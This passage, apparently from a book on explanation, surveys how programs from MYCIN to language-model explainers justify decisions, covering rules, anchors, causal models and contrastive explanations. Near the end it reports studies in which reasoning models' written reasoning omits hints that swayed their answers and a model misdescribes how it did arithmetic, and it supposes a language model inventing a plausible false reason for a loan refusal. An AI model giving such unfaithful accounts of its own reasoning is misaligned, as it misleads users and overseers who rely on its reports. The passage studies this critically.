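Whether people rated mechanism or purpose higher depended on the task, as expected if people value explanations they can use. But the ratings changed by less than a point. People who had to predict from the species still gave low ratings to "it's a glenta", the explanation that would help them most, and they rated mechanisms as highly as the people who needed them did. The match between task and explanation accounted for far less of the variation in ratings (partial η² = 0.04) than the type of explanation did (0.77). The second figure is high partly because people also rated circular explanations, which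 nearly everyone thought were terrible. Still, people seem to have fairly stable preferences that their immediate needs change only slightly.

This may not count against the communication-first account. Vasilyeva and colleagues had already told all the raters about the receptors and the oxygen, so that differences in knowledge couldn't affect the ratings. The explanations therefore gave the raters no new information, and the account, taken literally, predicts a goodness of about zero for all of them. Perhaps the raters imagined a listener who hadn't read the description, in which case their own task was irrelevant. A fairer test would be to withhold the facts, give people a real choice like Bob's, and see whether those who hear the explanation with the highest predicted goodness choose better than the rest.

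## How programs explain with if-then rules

Programmers had to choose a form of explanation long before psychologists ran such tests. In the 1970s some chose if-then rules, because a program that reaches its decisions by applying rules can explain a decision by displaying the rules it applied.

### "Why?" and "how?" in MYCIN

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning that it stored specialists' knowledge, in this case as if-then rules. It reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity, then tried to establish each condition in those rules from other rules or by asking the doctor.

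A doctor could type WHY to find out why MYCIN had asked a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the organism is rod-shaped, reacts in a certain way to a standard stain, can live with or without oxygen and did not infect the patient in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The display separates the three conditions MYCIN has already established from the one it is asking about.

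If the doctor asks WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule that uses the category. HOW works in the other direction and shows where a fact came from. MYCIN cites another rule when the doctor asks about the oxygen, but for the stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

To produce these answers, MYCIN keeps a tree of its goals, with the rules it tried for each goal and whether they succeeded. It answers WHY by moving up this tree and HOW by moving down it. The researchers wrote the rules in a small language of 60 basic functions, each with an English template to fill in, so MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation of it.

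These explanations have perfect fidelity, but Scott and colleagues justify the design on the grounds that they expect people to accept a program more readily if it can explain its actions. People can accept advice without understanding it, so this is a weak reason to think the rules would teach anyone much. Scott and colleagues also say that printing the rules is enough only if they adequately show why the program acted as it did, and Clancey came to think that the rules often didn't show this.

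### The reasons MYCIN's rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that when he joined the project in 1975, he knew what all the words in this rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Knowing this, a doctor might still give tetracycline to a child who would otherwise die. But the rule doesn't include the reason, so a doctor who has only the rule can't tell whether the danger is stained teeth or something much worse.

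The problem became serious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. He argues that the rules lacked three kinds of knowledge, which he calls support, structure and strategy.

Support is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structure is the way the concepts in the rules fit together. MYCIN's rules mention *E. coli* repeatedly, but the program had no information that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan behind the order in which a doctor considers possibilities. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first.

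Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were there only to control its questioning. One rule requires that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, but a student could easily read it as medical evidence and conclude that being over 17 makes the infection more likely. So an explanation can show the program's rule accurately and still give the student a false belief about medicine.

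Clancey's remedy was to connect each rule to a general story about infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. He describes a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. One rule links alcoholism to meningitis from *Diplococcus*, a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth and throat. The program explained that alcoholism lets such organisms into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. A student could use this explanation to think of other conditions that let fluid into the lungs, which MYCIN's original rule wouldn't have suggested.

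Clancey did not want to replace the rules with causal models. Doctors often can't say why the rules they follow are correct, and many steps in how an infection develops can't be confirmed in a patient. He thought students would be slow at ordinary cases if they worked through the causes every time, but would need the causes to understand new associations between diseases and symptoms. This fits the evidence that mechanisms help people with unfamiliar cases. Clancey's own evidence, however, is his analysis of the rules and his experience with GUIDON. He also mentions a false explanation that helped students. Doctors long taught them to think of bacteria eating glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis.

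In 1993 Clancey still defended the three categories but thought he had been wrong to treat MYCIN as an all-knowing expert whose knowledge students should absorb. If he could start again, he would challenge students to find cases where the program failed and explain why. This fits the evidence that people learn a lot from producing explanations themselves.

### Trees, lists and sets

Later programs learned their rules from records of past cases. A common result is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions. Suppose the bank's records produce this one:

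- Do the applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of income?
  - If yes: has she been a customer for ten years? If so, lend; if not, refuse.
  - If no: has she been bankrupt in the last five years? If so, refuse; if not, lend.

To explain a decision, a program follows the applicant's answers down the decision tree and joins them with "and". Mara's debts exceed 40 per cent of her income and she has been a customer for three years, so her rule is "if debts exceed 40 per cent of income and the applicant has been a customer for less than ten years, refuse". The tree has four endpoints, so it contains four rules.

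The same decisions can take the form of a decision list, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did:

1. If debts exceed 40 per cent and the applicant has been a customer for ten years, lend.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 40 per cent, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has been bankrupt in the last five years, refuse.
4. Otherwise, lend.

The third line looks like a ban on lending to recent bankrupts. But a heavily indebted bankrupt who has been a customer for ten years gets a loan under the first line. (This is an odd policy, but trees learned from data can contain oddities.) In a decision set, the rules have no order, so each must be right by itself:

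- If debts exceed 40 per cent and the applicant has been a customer for less than ten years, refuse.
- If debts are 40 per cent or less and the applicant has been bankrupt in the last five years, refuse.
- Lend to anyone whom neither rule covers.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, developed a method for learning such sets. It gives each candidate set of rules R a score and searches for a set with a high one:

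score(R) = λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

Each f measures something desirable, and each λ is a weight that determines how much it counts:

- f₁ and f₂ reward having few rules and few conditions in them.
- f₃ and f₄ reward little overlap, both between rules with the same outcome and between rules with different outcomes.
- f₅ rewards having at least one rule for every outcome.
- f₆ rewards accuracy by penalising rules for the cases they get wrong.
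- f₇ rewards covering many cases with at least one correct rule.

Overlap matters because a case may fall under two rules that disagree. If one rule refused anyone who had recently gone bankrupt and another accepted anyone who had been a customer for ten years, someone who fitted both couldn't tell from the rules whether she would be accepted. The program needs a tie-breaking procedure for such cases, and a default for cases that no rule covers. In the experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the tie-breaker or the default decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases, so even in a good decision set, the rules alone don't determine every decision.

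The method was slightly less accurate than an opaque model that combined 50 decision trees. On about 150,000 patients' records with six possible diagnoses, it produced 12 rules averaging about three conditions each. These rules scored 61.2 on a measure of how well a model ranks cases (50 is chance), while the opaque model scored 63.9. A decision list built from the same records had 11 rules but none for two rare blood cancers.

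Lakkaraju and colleagues justify using rules by citing earlier work as evidence that people generally find logical functions easy to understand. The experiments on conditionals only partly support this, since many people draw invalid inferences from a rule.

Their own user study better supports leaving out "else". On multiple-choice questions, people were 17 per cent more accurate and 22 per cent faster with a decision set than with a decision list. When they described in writing who would get a given outcome, they were three times as accurate with the set. They seem to have ignored the order of the rules in the list, because they mostly described both models as plain collections of conditions, which is correct only for a set. However, the two models were learned separately and contained different rules, which may explain some of the difference.

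The weights have less psychological support. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose them by searching for the most accurate rule set within fixed limits, such as a maximum of 15 rules. Lage and colleagues mention the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but they think only experiments can settle how long a rule should be. They are right to be cautious, since someone who can see the rules on a screen doesn't need to remember them.

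### Imitating an opaque model

If the bank's system is too complex to read, the bank can train a simple decision tree to imitate it. The bank runs the system on many applications, records its decisions, and trains the tree to predict those decisions rather than whether people repaid their loans. Craven and Shavlik (1996) extracted trees from neural networks this way. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a small number of short decision sets, chosen for how closely they match the system's decisions and how easy they are to read.

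Suppose the bank's opaque system treats 1,000 applicants as follows:

| Applicants | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Debts over 40%, customer under ten years, no guarantor | 192 | 192 |
| Debts over 40%, customer under ten years, guarantor | 8 | 2 |
| Debts over 40%, customer ten years or more | 50 | 6 |
| Debts 40% or less, recent bankruptcy | 30 | 30 |
| Debts 40% or less, no recent bankruptcy | 720 | 0 |

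The simple rule "refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent, otherwise lend" matches the system on 200 refusals and 720 loans, so its fidelity is 92 per cent. The tree from the last section matches it on 194 + 44 + 30 + 720 = 988 applications, a fidelity of 98.8 per cent.

This sounds excellent, but the tree does not match the real system for some applicants, such as Mara's sister. She has debts of 45 per cent, has been a customer for two years, and has an uncle who will guarantee her loan. The tree's rule for her is "refuse", while the real system lent to six of the eight people like her. Learning methods easily miss such small groups. For example, Lakkaraju and colleagues stopped dividing a group in their trees when it fell below 1 per cent of the data. With that limit, a tree trained on the bank's 1,000 applications could not have given these eight people their own rule.

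The sister can't see any of this from the tree. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) make this objection to any simple model that imitates a complex one. The simple model can't fully capture the complex one, and people can't tell where it is faithful, so it may lead them to wrong conclusions.

### Anchors

One way to explain a single decision by a program is to give a rule called an anchor, a set of conditions that is nearly always enough for the program to make the same decision, whatever the other facts are. Suppose a program that classifies film reviews labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor might be that the review contains the words "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the anchor can't be used to predict the label.

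Let f be the model, x the case it decided, A a rule that is true of x, and z a case drawn at random from some collection of similar cases. Then:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A is true of z)

coverage(A) = P(A is true of z)

Precision is how often the model makes the same decision when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. They can only estimate precision by sampling, so they require the rule to reach that precision with high probability.

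The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, drawing more samples when it is unclear which are best. It always finds an anchor, because even a useless rule that lists every fact about x counts as one.

If we treat the bank's 1,000 applications as the collection of similar cases, the candidates for Mara include:

| Rule for refusing Mara | Precision | Coverage |
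|---|---|---|
| Debts over 40% | 200/250 = 0.80 | 0.250 |
| Debts over 40%, customer under ten years | 194/200 = 0.97 | 0.200 |
| Debts over 40%, customer under ten years, no guarantor | 192/192 = 1.00 | 0.192 |

The first rule isn't precise enough. The other two are, and the search picks the second because it covers more people, even though the third makes no mistakes. The extra people are the eight with guarantors, most of whom got their loans. So the second rule has a precision of 97 per cent overall, but it is wrong three times out of four for people like Mara's sister.

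Two anchors can also conflict. Suppose that 150 of the applicants with low debts who got loans had guarantors, in addition to the eight applicants with high debts and guarantors. The rule "if someone guarantees the loan, lend" then has a precision of 156/158, or 0.99, and Mara's sister fits both this anchor and Mara's. Ribeiro and colleagues think such conflicts are unlikely, but suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the required precision. If the bank required a precision of 0.98, the search would have to add "no guarantor" to Mara's rule, which would then no longer apply to her sister.

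Anchors are useful for exposing strange behaviour. In one program that answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the word "what" was an anchor for the answer "dog", and the program gave that answer even when asked what floor was in the picture. An anchor for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested included being male and black, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite as evidence that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

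If-then rules called anchors are less useful for explaining borderline decisions. When a model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, almost any change to his details would have altered the prediction, so his anchor had nine conditions. The rule was accurate but would apply to hardly anyone else.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite two user studies, from 2007 and 2009, for the claim that people prefer rules to the alternatives, trust them more and, most important here, understand them better. A more specific reason to give a rule clear limits is that people tend to over-apply broad patterns. But such a rule, which Ribeiro and colleagues call an anchor, helps only if people accept that they can't use it to draw conclusions about cases outside its limits. In a small test by Ribeiro and colleagues, students did this fairly well, perhaps because they had studied machine learning and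 could answer "I don't know".

### Wording a rule for a particular reader

A rule can be correct and still seem wrong to its reader. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tried to address this problem in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*. One of their decision trees determines which children get a nursery place. A basic explanation links the conditions on the path through the tree to the outcome, for example that children with good health and very insecure childcare are almost certain to get priority.

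Their program also looks for facts that would lead someone to expect a different decision. Overall, the nursery puts 34 per cent of applicants on the waiting list, but only 19 per cent of those whose current childcare is in the category "critical". If the tree puts such a child on the waiting list, the explanation starts with the two percentages and an acknowledgement that one might have expected a different decision. Then it gives the other facts, such as the child's good health, that led to the decision together with critical childcare. The program describes differences in probability using earlier research on how people put them into words. For example, an event with a probability of 0.8 is "a great deal more likely" than one with a probability of 0.4.

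In one study, 41 people gave these explanations an average rating of 3.61 out of 5 for helping them understand the system's reasoning, compared with 3.02 for the basic ones. Another 42 people rated explanations of whether customers would leave a telephone company, and the difference (3.49 against 3.33) was not significant. The longer explanations averaged about 60 words and the basic ones 29, so length may account for some of the benefit, although Maruf and colleagues note that some long versions were no more popular than the short ones.

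The study draws on a theory that people are surprised when events conflict with what they could have worked out, and on Miller's view that explaining is a kind of conversation. The results fit the theory of surprise quite well, because people found the longer explanations especially valuable when they had guessed a different outcome. When they had guessed correctly, the extra sentence was probably a distraction. Because the program can't detect what a reader expects, it works out what someone who knew the percentages might expect, and the participants had just seen those percentages. They never had to apply the explanations to new cases.

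Maruf and colleagues let 89 people choose follow-up questions about a prediction of heart disease. Whatever goal the researchers had given them, people most often asked what would have to change for the prediction to be different. A single path through a decision tree doesn't show this, so the program has to compare it with other paths.

In 1982, Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* described a program that shortens chains of rules to suit what each user already knows. One chain leads from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones through bone breakdown and calcium in the blood and urine. Wallis and Shortliffe gave each concept a complexity score, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentions the start and end of the chain, plus any concepts with scores between the user's rating and two points above it.

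A user with a rating of 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the upper limit rises by two points, and the explanation adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. A user with a rating of 7 who asks how the gland causes bone breakdown gets the biochemistry. The designers can also mark a concept as important enough to mention to everyone.

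The study of conversation gives some support for leaving out what people already know. Mueller and colleagues, citing the philosopher Paul Grice, point out that explaining something a person already understands may wrongly suggest to her that she doesn't understand it. But a designer still has to work out which concepts a person with a rating of 3 already knows. Wallis and Shortliffe's complexity scores are the designers' own judgements, and a single rating can't show that a doctor knows a lot about bones and little about kidneys.

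*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that explains what smart devices do in a home or office, and adapts its explanations to people's roles as well as their knowledge. In the paper's example, Bob has set a rule that mutes the kitchen television during meetings in nearby rooms. His colleague Alice tries to play music there at lunch, but the television keeps going silent.

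To find the cause, SmartEx first collects every rule that could have muted the television. It then searches backwards through the log for a rule whose conditions held at the time and whose other actions, if any, happened at the same moment. This works only if no two rules conflict or duplicate each other, which Sadeghi and colleagues assume. The full explanation includes the rule, the person who set it and the events that triggered it. Shorter versions give only the rule, only the events, or only the fact that someone's rule muted the television.

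People get different versions of the explanation depending on whether they are busy, how often they have had the same explanation, how technical they are and what role they have. Alice gets the full version. Bob hears only that a meeting is going on and the television is playing, because he presumably knows his own rule. Dana, a visitor, hears only that Bob has set a rule and that it has just taken effect.

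Sadeghi and colleagues cite reviews of the social sciences, including Miller's, which conclude that explanations should suit what the listener already knows. These reviews support adapting explanations in general, but the designers guessed how to adapt them and report no user study. Such a guess can fail even in their own example, where Bob doesn't realise that his rule silenced the television. If he has forgotten the rule, hearing about the meeting will only puzzle him further. Dana's version is short partly to protect Bob's privacy, and she can't use it to predict when the television will go silent again.

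SmartEx writes its English explanations by filling in templates, as MYCIN did, though Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that a language model could write them instead. It could vary the wording more and answer follow-up questions, but it might also add a plausible reason that isn't in the rule, for example that Bob muted the television because Alice's music was too loud. A template can't add reasons of its own, so a designer who switched to a language model would have to check its sentences against the rule and the log.

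## How programs explain with causes, contrasts and purposes

Clancey wanted students to see the story of infection behind each of MYCIN's rules. A program that works out such stories for itself needs to represent what causes what. It usually does this with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that describe how each one responds when others change. The program can use these equations to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

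### A structural causal model of a fire

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, which then burns down. Their model has a variable for each match and one for the fire. Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one match is enough to burn the forest, the equation for the fire is:

fire = 1 if match₁ = 1 or match₂ = 1; otherwise 0

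If it takes both matches, the equation is:

fire = 1 if match₁ = 1 and match₂ = 1; otherwise 0

To find out what would have happened without the first match, a program sets match₁ to 0, leaves everything else alone and recalculates whether the forest burns. It still burns if the equation joins the matches with "or", but not if it joins them with "and". The equations work only from cause to effect, so if a fire brigade had saved the forest, the arsonists would still have dropped their matches. For the same reason, such a model can explain a shadow by the height of a flagpole but not the height by the shadow.

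By a simple test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. In the "or" case, where either match is enough to start the fire, neither arsonist passes. Halpern and Pearl therefore let us change other variables during the test, within limits. If we suppose that the second arsonist dropped nothing, the fire depends on the first arsonist's match, so the first arsonist counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the second arsonist a cause too.

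### Explanations relative to what someone knows

A cause is not yet an explanation, because the explainee may already know about it. Halpern and Pearl represent her knowledge as the list of situations that she considers possible. A statement explains an event to her if it meets four conditions:

- The event happens in every situation on her list.
- In every situation where the statement is true, it gives a cause of the event.
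- No part of the statement would be enough by itself.
- The statement is true in some situations on her list and false in others, so she doesn't know it already.

Suppose that it takes either both matches or a stroke of lightning to burn the forest. An investigator knows that the forest burned, and considers three situations possible:

| Situation | First match | Second match | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
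| A | Dropped | Not dropped | Yes |
| B | Not dropped | Dropped | Yes |
| C | Dropped | Dropped | No |

"The first arsonist dropped a match" is true in A and C, but it is not an explanation, because in A the lightning burned the forest and one match could not have done it. "Both arsonists dropped matches" qualifies because it is true only in C, where the matches did cause the fire. "There was lightning" also qualifies, although the two statements can't both be true. The basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true, but Halpern and Pearl note that this requirement is easy to add.

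If the investigator learns that there was no lightning, only C is left. Nothing can then explain the fire to her, because she already knows why it happened.

In the full version of the definition, an explanation can also include part of the causal model. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer. A doctor already knows this and needs to hear about his job. The first person needs a generalisation and the doctor a particular fact, as people who want to fit explanations to the question would expect. But unlike the communication-first account, the definition leaves out what the explainee has to decide.

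Most everyday explanations meet the second condition only partly. If Victoria comes back tanned from the Canary Islands, we credit her holiday. But it might have been cloudy there, and she might have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation and define its goodness as the probability that it caused the tan, given that she went.

Halpern and Pearl point out a weakness in their own definition. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty tube could be responsible, and that screens sometimes go blank for reasons nobody understands. If the model leaves those unknown reasons in the background, the blank screen may have no full explanation. If someone adds a variable for them, that variable can become an explanation, although nobody has learned anything about televisions. Halpern and Pearl compare this to naming a cluster of symptoms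 so that the name can explain them. A program that explains from a causal model can therefore give answers as empty as "a multi-step process", depending on who built the model.

### What Miller's review asked of designers

Halpern and Pearl judged their definition by how well it handled examples. Tim Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, instead drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things. Miller complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the people who understand a system best are poorly suited to judge whether its explanations help anyone else.

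He asked designers to take four findings into account. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so a program has to work out which alternative they have in mind. They expect to hear one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, so the program has to choose which to give. They find statistics unsatisfying without a cause that explains them. Explaining is also social, because a good explainer considers what the other person already believes.

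Vasil and Lombrozo's experiments qualify the finding about statistics, because strong covariation raised ratings of an explanation more than a mechanism did. Evidence about how people explain things also doesn't establish that programs should explain things the same way. Miller notes that people's biases affect which causes they select, and a program that copies their selections may copy the biases too.

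### A causal model for a program that learns

Some programs learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Suppose one learns to run a greenhouse and gets a higher score for a larger harvest. After many attempts, it opens the vents on damp mornings, but it may have learned only that this tends to raise its score, not why.

Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, addressed this with action influence models, which are structural causal models that include the program's actions. For the greenhouse, part of the model might be:

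open vents → drier air → less mould → larger harvest

If asked why it opened the vents, the program can follow the arrows and answer that opening them dries the air and prevents mould, which protects the harvest. Because the chain ends at the program's goal, the answer gives a purpose as well as a mechanism. If asked why it didn't turn on the heating instead, the program can compare this chain with the one that starts from the heater.

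Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* that the method works only if someone knows in advance which features might have a causal effect. Fidelity is also a problem when a program learned its behaviour without the causal model, because the chain then shows what opening the vents achieves but not how the program came to open them. For example, if the greenhouse program opens the vents in response to the time of day, its explanation will still refer to mould.

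### Shortening a causal chain

A program that does reason in explicit steps has the opposite problem, since it can report far more of them than anyone wants. Miller and his colleagues worked on this with Consensus, a program that detects events such as illegal fishing by combining ship-tracking data with written reports. To predict a blizzard in Alaska, it notes that the weather service has forecast high winds, then that high winds have consequently been forecast, and so on through ever longer combinations of the same facts. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, shorten such chains with three rules:

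- Flatten Logic removes restatements, along with steps that only join facts with "and".
- Flatten Rules removes the generalisation that links the facts to the conclusion. In this case it is that a blizzard is likely when the ground is cold, the air humid, the wind strong and the snowfall heavy.
- Filter Knowledge removes background facts, such as that 35 degrees is more than 25 in the explanation of a heatwave.

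After the first two rules, the blizzard explanation is a single sentence that lists four forecasts.

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six pairs of explanations, a shorter and a longer version side by side, and rated both from 1 to 7 on five statements. Removing the generalisations did the most harm. In one comparison where the versions differed only in this way, people's agreement that they understood the prediction averaged 6.15 with the generalisations and 5.15 without. One participant found an explanation of fog disjointed without them.

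People hardly missed the trivial logic, and 65 per cent thought including it added nothing helpful. Background facts were harder to judge. People considered the comparison of temperatures common sense, but some wanted to know the humidity when the program predicted an asthma outbreak during a thunderstorm. Five people with a defence background mostly agreed with the online participants. One of them valued the definition of illegal fishing, which does not have to involve fish.

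So a causal explanation may need a general rule to be coherent, which would count against treating rules and causes as rivals. However, two of the five statements were about whether the explanation was complete and detailed enough, which favors a longer version. People could also compare the two versions and see exactly what the shorter one lacked. If they had seen it alone, they might have supplied the missing rule themselves. Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction but did not test understanding.

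### Contrasts from a tree of goals

Another way to shorten an explanation is to say only why one thing happened rather than the alternative someone has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for programs that choose their actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. A program's options form a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it.

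In his example, an office robot wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. When someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
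- Ann was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Suppose the person asks instead why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's. The program finds the point in the tree where the two options separate. It drops the goals and conditions that both options share and keeps whatever is relevant to the choice between them. The two remaining parts are that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program considers every other action that was possible at that point and keeps any part relevant to at least one of them.

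Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing.

He then analysed the responses of 104 people, who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. They received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and the drone's results were similar. People rated their understanding significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios, and that difference could easily be due to chance. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who got none.

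Winikoff found that people preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. He suggests that a contrastive explanation fails if it addresses a different alternative from the one people had in mind. In one scenario, the program explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. This would not have helped someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff recommends letting people state the alternative themselves.

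Like MYCIN's, these explanations have perfect fidelity. But the program produces only a list of parts, which Winikoff put into English by hand.

### Theories of explanation as prompts

Language models can do that writing and also follow instructions about what makes a good explanation. *iLLuMinaTE* uses them to explain predictions about whether students will pass an online course. A prediction program examines five weeks of each student's behaviour, such as how regularly they study and how they use the videos. A separate explanation method estimates which features mattered to the prediction. A language model then selects causes according to a theory of explanation, and a final prompt turns its report into brief advice.

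The researchers wrote eight versions of the selection prompt. In one, they told the model to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. In another, they told it to leave out anything the student already knows, and in a third they used Halpern and Pearl's framework.

In one study, 114 students imagined that the predictions were about them and repeatedly picked the best of four explanations. Three of the four came from the language model, so random choices would have favoured the model 75 per cent of the time. The students chose one of its explanations 89.5 per cent of the time. They rated the explanations from different theories about equally, and may just have liked clear prose with advice in it, whatever theory the model was following.

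The researchers also used a simulation to estimate that students' performance would improve by 13.5 to 20.7 per cent, depending on the explanation method, if they acted on the advice. Each participant chose an action, such as attempting more problems, and the researchers adjusted the data of simulated students to match and ran a prediction program again. As with Mara's loan, a change that leads a program to predict a better outcome doesn't necessarily produce that outcome.

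Human experts and a language model judged whether each text relied solely on the output of the explanation method. With the basic prompt for contrastive explanations, only 45 to 65 per cent of texts were judged to do so, although the same texts met nearly 90 per cent of the criteria for a contrastive explanation.

When the prompt told the model to rephrase the question before answering, about 99 per cent of texts passed. So a better prompt can keep a language model close to its source. But the source may still be wrong, because the explanation method only approximates how the prediction program works.

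### A language model that questions a simulator

A designer can let a language model run experiments instead of giving it a finished list of causes. AXIS, which Gyevnár and colleagues first released in 2025, does this for traffic. It uses a psychological theory about why we blame a crash on a drunk driver and not on the tree he hit. According to the theory, we imagine variations of the event, and in these the crash tends to happen when he is drunk and not when he is sober.

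Suppose someone asks why a blue car moved into the left lane. AXIS works as follows:

1. It turns the record of positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text for the language model.
2. The model chooses an experiment. With a "remove" prompt, it takes a vehicle out of the scene. With a "what if" prompt, it makes a vehicle do something else at a given time. It can also add a vehicle or look up what one was doing.
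3. The simulator replays the traffic with that change, and AXIS turns the result into text.
4. The model writes a provisional explanation and chooses another experiment. It stops after ten rounds, or sooner if it judges that it has enough information.
5. The model combines all the results into a final answer.

In one run, when the model removed an orange car, the blue car stayed in its lane. When the model kept the orange car and made the blue car stay in its lane, both safety and efficiency fell. A third car was irrelevant. The resulting explanation was that the blue car had changed lanes because the orange car had cut in and slowed it down.

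Gyevnár and colleagues also gave the record to the language model GPT-4.1 without a simulator. It wrote that the orange car had moved ahead and created space for the blue car. This sounds just as reasonable, but the orange car was actually an obstacle.

Researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenes. Another language model scored each explanation for correctness on a five-point scale by comparing it with an expert's account. With AXIS, the average score rose by between 0.23 and 0.64 points for all five models. The scoring model also used the explanations to guess the car's goal and next action. With AXIS, its guesses about the goal were more accurate for four models, while its guesses about the next action were more accurate for two and less accurate for three.

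The reported gains in correctness are probably overstated, because Gyevnár and colleagues scored AXIS on its best round for each question, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. The scores are also weak evidence of how people would respond to the explanations, because the marking model took off points for leaving out exact times and distances, details most people would find tedious.

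AXIS can discover a cause only if its language model tests for it. In scenes where another driver behaved irrationally, the models never tested irrational actions, so they mostly missed the cause. In scenes with hidden vehicles, the models either missed those vehicles or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well choose better experiments.

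### Good form without fidelity

In Winikoff's program, the contrast in an explanation comes from the tree the program used to decide what to do. A language model can write a contrast whether or not it reflects how a decision was made. Suppose the bank's system refused Mara because of her postcode. If the bank asks a language model for a contrastive explanation, the model could write that the bank refused her and not her neighbour because he has been a customer for ten years. This explanation selects one cause, answers the question she had in mind and suits what she knows, as Miller recommends, but it is false, and she could not tell that from the wording.

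A language model's explanation of its own answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length and detail didn't show that an explanation was honest.

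Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a language model adds 36 and 59. One part of its computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, a valid method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

Fidelity may matter less than this suggests. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) count an explanation as successful if it gives a person a picture of the system that her later observations don't contradict. They think fidelity helps with this but isn't strictly necessary. After all, people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee that they are correct.

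They also warn that people fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, often by imagining the machine as a person. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a sign, so it speeds, and then a bump throws it off the road. Someone who hears only that the car was speeding may conclude that it ignores speed limits. She will discover her mistake if she watches it pass enough signs.

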